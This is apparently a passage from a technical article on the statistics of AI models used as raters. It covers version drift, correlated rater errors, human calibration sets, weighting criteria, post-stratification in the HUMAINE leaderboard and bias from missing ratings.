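Severity is one of the easier problems to correct, because each AI rater's thresholds in a factorization can account for a constant difference. But the difference isn't always constant. On two of four sets of English essays, the AI raters were stricter with better essays. On another they were stricter with worse essays, and on the fourth there was no such pattern.

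An AI rater's severity can also change with its instructions. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese scoring guide, the AI raters stayed in nearly the same order from lenient to strict, but paraphrasing the English guide changed the order considerably. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of ten questions about hate speech, four of their nine AI raters became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. It therefore makes sense to treat an AI model as a different rater when its instructions change.

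New model versions need the same treatment. Sunkavalli measured how the average score for the same essays changed when one model replaced another from the same provider.

| Change | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

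If a team scored its January outputs with Sonnet 4.5 and its June outputs with Sonnet 4.6, the scores might fall by 133 points even if quality hadn't changed. Teams can't always keep using the old version. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

The evidence on halo is less clear. In the planned comparison, the average leftover correlation between criteria was 0.26 for AI raters and 0.15 for trained people, which suggested that the AI raters had more halo. But the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When the AI raters scored the same essays and traits as human raters, their median correlations on two sets of essays were 0.19 and 0.37, lower than those of both human raters on each set. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

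AI raters also have difficulty with different criteria than people do. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 small open-weight AI models. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far each group's ratings were from its model's predictions. These errors had a correlation of only 0.15 between the two groups. AI raters had unusually large errors when rating whether a summary was consistent with the article, while people had unusually large errors when rating coherence. A team that can afford only some human ratings might therefore collect more of them for factual consistency than for coherence.

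### Why 24 AI raters are not 24 witnesses

If AI raters' errors were independent, averaging enough of them would remove the errors. Errors that the raters share don't cancel, just as a person's overall impression didn't cancel across five criteria. If the errors of any two AI raters have a correlation of $\rho$, then $K$ raters carry as much information as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

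| Correlation between errors | 8 AI raters | 24 AI raters | Unlimited AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 24 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, tripling the number of AI raters from 8 to 24 adds almost nothing. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, predictions improved most with the first few AI raters, then began to level off, which the paper attributes to a possible lack of diversity. This is expected when the same Gemini model plays every character. A character can change how much weight the model gives to tone or detail, but playing a fact-checker won't help the model detect a false claim if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

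Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. All nine of Sachdeva and Boudol's AI raters, from eight developers, labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. If each had independently been equally likely to fall on either side of the median, all nine would have fallen on the same side less than 1% of the time. All nine also had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted. Zhang and colleagues' three AI raters all favoured the second position, so combining them could not cancel their position biases, as Zhang and colleagues suggest it does. Showing each pair in both orders removed the bias.

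Two of the studies have enough data for a rough estimate of how much error AI raters share. In the first, Sunkavalli's, a typical AI rater's scores still had an RMSE of about 160 points against the human marks after a correction for average severity. Disagreement between AI raters about particular essays and variation between repeated calls account for only about 4,300 of the mean squared error of about 25,700. The other five-sixths must come from errors that the AI raters share or from noise in the human marks. The study can't separate the two because each Portuguese essay had only one human mark.

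For the same reason, asking one AI rater repeatedly is a poor use of money. In this study, eight calls instead of one would reduce the variance due to repetition from 1,877 to 235. They would not reduce the shared error or the variance of 3,471 from an AI rater's own consistent tendency to score an essay high or low.

The second estimate comes from Cong and colleagues' Rasch models, whose quality estimates had a reliability of 0.95 for the AI raters and 0.86 for the people. If both groups had been measuring the same quality with independent errors, their estimates would have correlated at about $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.86} = 0.90$. The actual correlation was 0.37, so the AI raters agreed well with each other about something that differed substantially from what these people valued.

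Some of that gap came from disagreement between experts and crowdworkers, since the rank correlation rose to 0.69 with only the expert human raters and the seven largest AI models. The BayesJudge results, which used summaries and ratings from the same source, showed a similar disagreement.

### What a human calibration set can reveal

Agreement between AI raters is no evidence against a shared bias. Detecting one requires human ratings of some of the same outputs. In Sunkavalli's audit, a sample of human-marked essays was enough to correct each AI rater's average severity.

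| Human-marked essays | Average RMSE after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

These results closely follow the formula $160\sqrt{1+1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of human-marked essays, so collecting thousands more would not have brought the error below about 160. With a pass mark of 600, one strict AI rater wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After a correction based on 100 human-marked essays, it still wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the AI raters should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

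To go further, the model has to learn which outputs AI raters misjudge. The two-stage factorization can learn this through the human weights if the bias has its own factor. Suppose AI raters reward length and people don't. If some AI raters reward it more than others, the first stage can separate length from quality, and the second stage can give length a human weight of zero.

If every AI rater rewards length to the same degree, the first stage can't reliably separate length from quality. Suppose each AI rater's score is quality plus half of length. A short response with quality 1 and length 0 and a long response with quality 0.5 and length 1 both score 1. The human labels will show that people prefer the short one, but the model may be unable to generalize that preference to other responses. The analyst can solve this by adding length as a predictor or by including an AI rater told to ignore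 length.

Errors that no AI rater notices are even harder to deal with. If all the AI raters accept the same false claim, their ratings don't distinguish that response from a true one. People who check facts can find such errors in the calibration set, but a model trained on AI ratings can't find them in the remaining responses.

It helps to have at least two people rate each output in the calibration set. Let an AI rater's score be the output's quality plus a shared error $s$ and a separate error. Let a person's score be the quality plus independent noise $n$. Subtracting the human score from the score of each of two AI raters, $a$ and $b$, gives two differences with covariance

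$$\text{same person: } \operatorname{Var}(s)+\operatorname{Var}(n) \qquad\qquad \text{different people: } \operatorname{Var}(s)$$

If an analyst compares AI raters $a$ and $b$ with the same person, that person's noise looks like a bias the AI raters share. Comparing $a$ with one person and $b$ with another avoids this. Suppose the AI raters' shared error has a variance of 0.5, each AI rater's separate error has a variance of 0.5, and human noise has a variance of 1. The correlation between the two AI-minus-human differences is then 0.75 with the same person but 0.25 with different people.

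The outputs in the set should be a random sample from every AI model under evaluation, including new ones, because a bias towards one model's style may not show in another model's responses. If the difference between AI and human scores for a single output has a standard deviation of one point, then 100 outputs are enough to estimate the average bias with a standard error of 0.1. Estimating it that precisely for each of ten AI models would take 1,000 outputs.

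A calibration set also needs updating when an AI rater changes. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. This check requires no new human ratings, but correcting the new version's scores to match people's requires human scores for those essays.

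Calibration can only make AI raters agree with the people who rated the calibration set. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive responses than in hesitant ones. An AI rater calibrated to those crowdworkers would learn to miss the same errors, so the calibration ratings for factual accuracy should come from people who have checked the claims.

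## How do the estimates become a decision, and whose views does it reflect?

A factorization can estimate that one response is more helpful but less harmless than another, but it can't settle which to use, because that also depends on how much helpfulness a team would give up for harmlessness and on whose scores count. The criterion factors in a CP model only describe how scores on each criterion vary with raters' tastes, so they aren't weights for making this tradeoff.

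### Weights, minimum standards and separate scores

Suppose three responses to a prompt have the estimated scores in the first two columns below. The last two columns show their weighted sums.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | 70% helpfulness, 30% harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.80 | 4.12 |
| Y | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.85 | 3.91 |
| Z | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.95 | 3.73 |

A weighted sum selects Z if the criteria have equal weights and X if helpfulness has a weight of 70%. With the 70% weight, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for a loss of 2.3 points of harmlessness, however low the harmlessness score is. A team could instead set a minimum harmlessness score, such as 3.5, and choose the most helpful response that meets it, which is Y. No weights would select Y, because either X or Z always has a higher weighted sum.

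Reporting each criterion separately rules out a response only if another is better on both, so X, Y and Z all remain. This suits a leaderboard because its readers want different things. Petrova and colleagues' HUMAINE leaderboard included 54 AI models in July 2026. Bhatia (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ranked 14th on task performance, 29th on communication style and 27th overall. Someone who mainly wants practical answers would learn more from the task performance rank than from the overall rank.

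A weighted sum makes sense when strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. For example, useful detail might make up for clumsy phrasing. A minimum standard is better for faults that nothing can excuse, such as dangerous instructions. But with a cutoff of 3.5, for instance, an output scoring 3.51 passes and one scoring 3.49 fails, even though estimates from a few ratings aren't precise enough to tell them apart.

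An analyst could try to learn the weights from the data by checking how strongly each criterion predicts raters' overall preferences. These weights would describe the trade-offs people made among the outputs they saw, and those outputs may have posed little danger. In the HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues found that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, so the overall votes contain little evidence about how much people would give up for safety.

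Combining ranks seems to avoid the need to weight the criteria. In *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models*, Harman and Scheuerman first look for a model that beats every other model on a majority of criteria. If there isn't one, they use a Borda count, which gives each model points for its rank on each criterion and adds them up. In their example, with 67 models and eight categories from the HELM benchmark collection, Llama 2 came first on accuracy but seventh overall.

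However, a Borda count has weights too, because every criterion with the same number of ranks counts equally. It also ignores the size of the gaps between models. Llama 2 came seventh partly because it had no scores for three of the eight categories, and the method gave it low ranks there. On the other five categories, it earned more points than five of the six models ranked above it overall.

### The probability of meeting two conditions at once

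Suppose a team will replace output B with output A only if A is more helpful and A's average harmlessness score is at least 3.5. A's lead in helpfulness has a posterior mean of 0.6 points and a standard deviation of 0.4. A's average harmlessness score has a posterior mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If both posteriors are normal, A is more helpful with probability 0.933 and meets the harmlessness threshold with probability 0.841.

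Multiplying these gives 0.785, but that is the probability of both only if they are independent. Without that assumption, the Fréchet inequalities, which Mueller and Pearl explain in *Fréchet Inequalities* (2019), give the possible range:

$$\max\{0,\; P(H)+P(S)-1\} \;\leq\; P(H \text{ and } S) \;\leq\; \min\{P(H),\,P(S)\}$$

Here $H$ means that A is more helpful and $S$ means that A meets the standard. The probability that both are true must lie between 0.774 and 0.841.

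Joint posterior draws narrow this range to a single estimate, the share of draws that meet both conditions. With 1,000 draws, the counts might be as follows.

| | A meets the standard | A fails the standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is more helpful | 807 | 126 | 933 |
| B is more helpful | 34 | 33 | 67 |
| Total | 841 | 159 | 1,000 |

The estimated joint probability is 0.807. It is higher than 0.785 because the errors in the two estimates are positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.5 in this example. The halo effect could produce such a correlation. If the correlation were −0.5, the joint probability would be 0.775. BPTF-MC has no term for the halo effect, so its draws would probably understate the correlation.

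If the team requires a probability of 0.80 to choose A over B, it would choose A using the joint draws but keep B if it assumed independence. However, the joint estimate of 0.807 is only 0.007 above the threshold, and its standard error is 0.012 with 1,000 draws that are independent of one another. The team would need about 13,000 such draws to reduce two standard errors to 0.007.

Separate point estimates lose nearly all of this information. They show A ahead by 0.6 points and half a point above the standard, so A passes both tests, but they don't show how likely either result is to be wrong. Fitting a separate Bayesian model to each criterion would give the probabilities of 0.933 and 0.841, but not how the two results are related. Without that, the probability of meeting every standard can only be narrowed to a range, which widens as criteria are added. If an output meets each of five standards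 with probability 0.9, the probability that it meets all five could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment reduces symptoms but has side effects. Kavelaars, Mulder and Kaptein (2019), in *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials*, compare several decision rules. These include an "All" rule, which requires an improvement on every outcome, and a "Compensatory" rule, which requires the weighted sum of the treatment differences to be positive. *Bayesian multivariate logistic regression for superiority and inferiority decision-making* (2022) applies both rules to treatments whose effects vary between patients, using the share of MCMC draws that satisfy each rule.

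Kavelaars and colleagues explain that a positive correlation between the estimated differences makes the All rule easier to satisfy and the Compensatory rule harder. If the differences on two criteria each have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average has a standard deviation of 0.28 when they are independent and 0.35 when their correlation is 0.5. The printed formula for the All rule uses the smallest separate probability instead of the joint probability. In the example with A and B, this formula would give 0.841 instead of 0.807, so a team that required 0.82 would wrongly conclude that A was likely enough to meet both conditions.

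The threshold is itself a value judgement. Suppose choosing A gains one unit of value if it meets both conditions and loses $L$ units if it doesn't. Choosing A is worthwhile on average only if the probability of success exceeds $L/(1+L)$. If a failure loses nine times as much as a success gains, the threshold is 0.9, and the team should keep B.

### Whose average?

An average harmlessness score of 4.0 can hide serious disagreement. If 80% of people would give A an average of 4.6 and the other 20% would give it 1.6, A passes a standard of 3.5 even though a fifth of the population finds it harmful. If that fifth is missing from the ratings, the average won't include their view. An "average user" like the one Morise and colleagues added to their hotel data represents only the available raters.

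Post-stratification corrects for the mix of raters. It estimates each group's average score and then weights the groups by their share of the population:

$$\theta^{\text{pop}}_{jk} = \sum_g w_g\,\theta_{gjk}$$

where $w_g$ is the population share of group $g$. In this invented example, most of the raters are young.

| Age | Share of raters | Share of population | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
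| 18–34 | 60% | 30% | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 35–54 | 30% | 35% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 55 and over | 10% | 35% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Average over raters | | | 4.10 | 3.85 |
| Average over population | | | 3.77 | 3.91 |

A is better for the people who took part, but B is better for the population. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 10% of the raters now determine 35% of the result. With 100 raters and a standard deviation of one point within each group, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.13, which is the precision that about 56 raters from a representative sample would give. A hierarchical model can reduce this noise, but it pulls the smallest group's estimate towards the majority's.

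A factorization can give each group its own prior mean for severity and taste. For every posterior draw, the analyst averages the predictions within each group and then combines those averages using the population weights, so the result includes the uncertainty about each group. A group's severity cancels when outputs are compared with each other, but it affects whether an output meets a minimum standard. The team therefore has to decide whether a group that scores everything lower is using the scale differently or has stricter values.

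Weighting only helps if it uses the right characteristics. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends using those that affect both who takes part and how they rate. A team then needs to know how these characteristics are distributed in the population, from a census or a good survey. Age is a sensible candidate because age groups differed more than the other demographic groups in the politeness and offensiveness ratings that *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) analyses.

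The team also has to decide which population of outputs the estimates should represent. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) divides the items in an evaluation into strata and weights each stratum by its share of all the items. The result is unbiased even if people rated some strata much more heavily than others, provided that the team fixed the number of ratings per stratum before seeing any scores. A team could therefore collect extra ratings of responses to dangerous requests without giving those requests too much weight in the overall average.

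### Post-stratification in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a large application of this approach, in which 23,404 people compared 28 AI models. They belonged to 22 overlapping groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked the better model or declared a tie on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity and adaptiveness, trust and safety, and overall preference.

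Petrova and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian version of Davidson's model for ties. For each dimension, the skill of AI model $i$ in the eyes of a participant is

$$\theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}\right)$$

where each $u$ is an adjustment for the participant's group. The adjustments share a prior whose spread the model learns from the votes. To get the population's view, the researchers replace each adjustment with its average over the groups, weighted by population share. They then calculate how many points each AI model would expect from one match against each of the others, with half a point for a tie.

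Age made the largest difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike Magistral Medium, did better with older participants. Chance would shift ranks somewhat even if every group had the same preferences, because many models have nearly equal scores. But it doesn't obviously explain why ranks shifted about twice as much in age groups as in the others, since all 22 groups had similar amounts of data.

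The differences between dimensions are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on all five in the paper's results section, but according to the discussion section, a DeepSeek model leads on communication style.

The weighting uses the population shares for age, ethnicity and politics separately. This gives the right average skill if the three effects add up, but not if, for example, age matters more among Conservatives than among Labour voters. The researchers tested this assumption on tie rates. The interaction between age and politics explained 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups in the United States, while the interaction between politics and ethnicity explained 50% in Britain. Noise may have inflated the British figure because some groups were tiny, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK. Tie rates also don't show which model people preferred, so the test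 provides little evidence about whether the rankings are right.

Averaging the skills before converting them to win probabilities can also misstate how many people prefer a model. Suppose half the population has a Bradley-Terry gap of 2 in A's favour and the other half a gap of 1 in B's favour. A would win 88% of comparisons in the first half and 27% in the second, or 57% overall. The average gap is 0.5 in A's favour, which implies 62%. HUMAINE's group differences may be too small for this to matter much, but averaging the probabilities instead would avoid the problem.

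All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants. Prolific sells access to research participants, and Sinha (2025) writes on the company's website that leading AI labs want its experts to evaluate their models. The company therefore benefits if developers decide they need demographically varied raters. The paper passed peer review at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and its data are public, so others can check the results.

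Weighting can correct the share of people over 55, but people over 55 who take online studies may like different AI models from those who don't. Prolific's claim, in its summary of the paper, that the leaderboard "reflects the population rather than the sample" is therefore too strong. According to Bhatia, fewer than 3% of the conversations involved technical assistance, so a software company should not expect its users to rank the models in the same order.

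### When low scores go missing

Weighting by group also fails if people's opinions of an output affect whether they rate it. Suppose 100 people see a response that offends 40 of them. Those 40 would give it a harmlessness score of 1, and the other 60 would give it a 4.

| | Scores of 1 | Scores of 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 40 | 60 | 2.80 |
| 75% of offended people and 10% of others skip it | 10 | 54 | 3.53 |
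| 10% of offended people and 75% of others skip it | 36 | 15 | 1.88 |

If offended people tend to skip the question, the response passes a standard of 3.5 that it should clearly fail. If they are more likely than others to answer, the response looks worse than it is. Adding raters would not help in either case, because the same kinds of people would still be underrepresented.

Statisticians call scores missing at random if, given the recorded data, the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on its value. A factorization can handle such gaps. If the people who skipped a response gave low scores to similar ones, the model can predict that they would have scored it low too. But if people skip whatever offends them, their low scores will be missing from the data and the model will predict scores that are too high.

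Both directions of bias occur. Vernade and Cappé (2015), in *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation*, found that people were more likely to rate films they liked. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that dissatisfied users press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in AI products more often. Missing answers can also distort the mix of raters. In *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language, women said they didn't understand an item 5% of the time and men 3%. Discarding those answers, as many projects do, removes a larger share of the women's data.

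**Random assignment** prevents people from choosing what to rate. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked listeners of an online radio service to rate ten songs chosen at random, then compared these ratings with the ones listeners had given by choice. The random songs got far fewer scores of 4 and 5. About 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

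Most AI evaluations assign outputs to raters, which prevents bias from raters choosing what to score, unless they can skip. The rating form should therefore record each skip and the reason for it, and the team can ask a random sample of raters who skipped to give a score. Some scores will still be missing, because nobody should have to read disturbing material to complete a dataset.

**Modelling the missingness** means also estimating how likely people are to rate an item, depending on the score they would give it. Marlin and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 400 listeners who had rated both songs they chose and songs picked at random. Listeners had rated about 22% of the songs they would give a 5, but only 1% of those they would give a 1. They then trained two models on the ratings people had chosen to give and tested them on random songs. The average error was 1.21 points for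 the model that ignored the missingness and 0.71 for the model that included it.

When the second model learned the probabilities itself, starting from a prior based on those 400 listeners, it still beat the first, but by much less. It tended to infer that almost all the missing ratings were 2s. The large improvement depended on having some random ratings.

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to do without them in a simulation of user feedback on AI responses. They used GPT-4's scores as the truth and made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond. The true share of good responses was 62%, but only 26% of the feedback was positive. Post-stratifying by topic raised the estimate to 36%, because satisfied and dissatisfied users still responded at different rates within each topic. Adding priors on those response rates raised the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

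The priors nearly built in the answer, because they centred the response rate of satisfied users on 7%, exactly the simulation's average before any extra responses from dissatisfied users. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the method's error was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the uncorrected average.

Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can get the values for these priors from its own feedback, but the relative response rates depend on how many users are satisfied. Suppose 10,000 conversations produce 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. Dissatisfied users respond twice as often as satisfied users if half of all users are satisfied, and eight times as often if 80% are. A company can't tell from the counts which is true, so it needs outside information, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

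**Sensitivity analysis** is the fallback when no such information exists. It doesn't estimate the missing scores, but asks how low they would have to be to change the decision. In the example with 100 people, 36 skipped the response and the other 64 gave it an average of 3.53. If the missing scores average $m$, the overall average is

$$\frac{64 \times 3.53 + 36m}{100}$$

The response meets the standard of 3.5 only if $m$ is at least 3.44. A team should therefore reject the response if it thinks the people who skipped it would have scored it even a tenth of a point lower than those who rated it. With posterior draws, the analyst can subtract an assumed amount from the predictions for the people who skipped, recalculate the probability of meeting the standard, and report how large the amount must be to change the decision.
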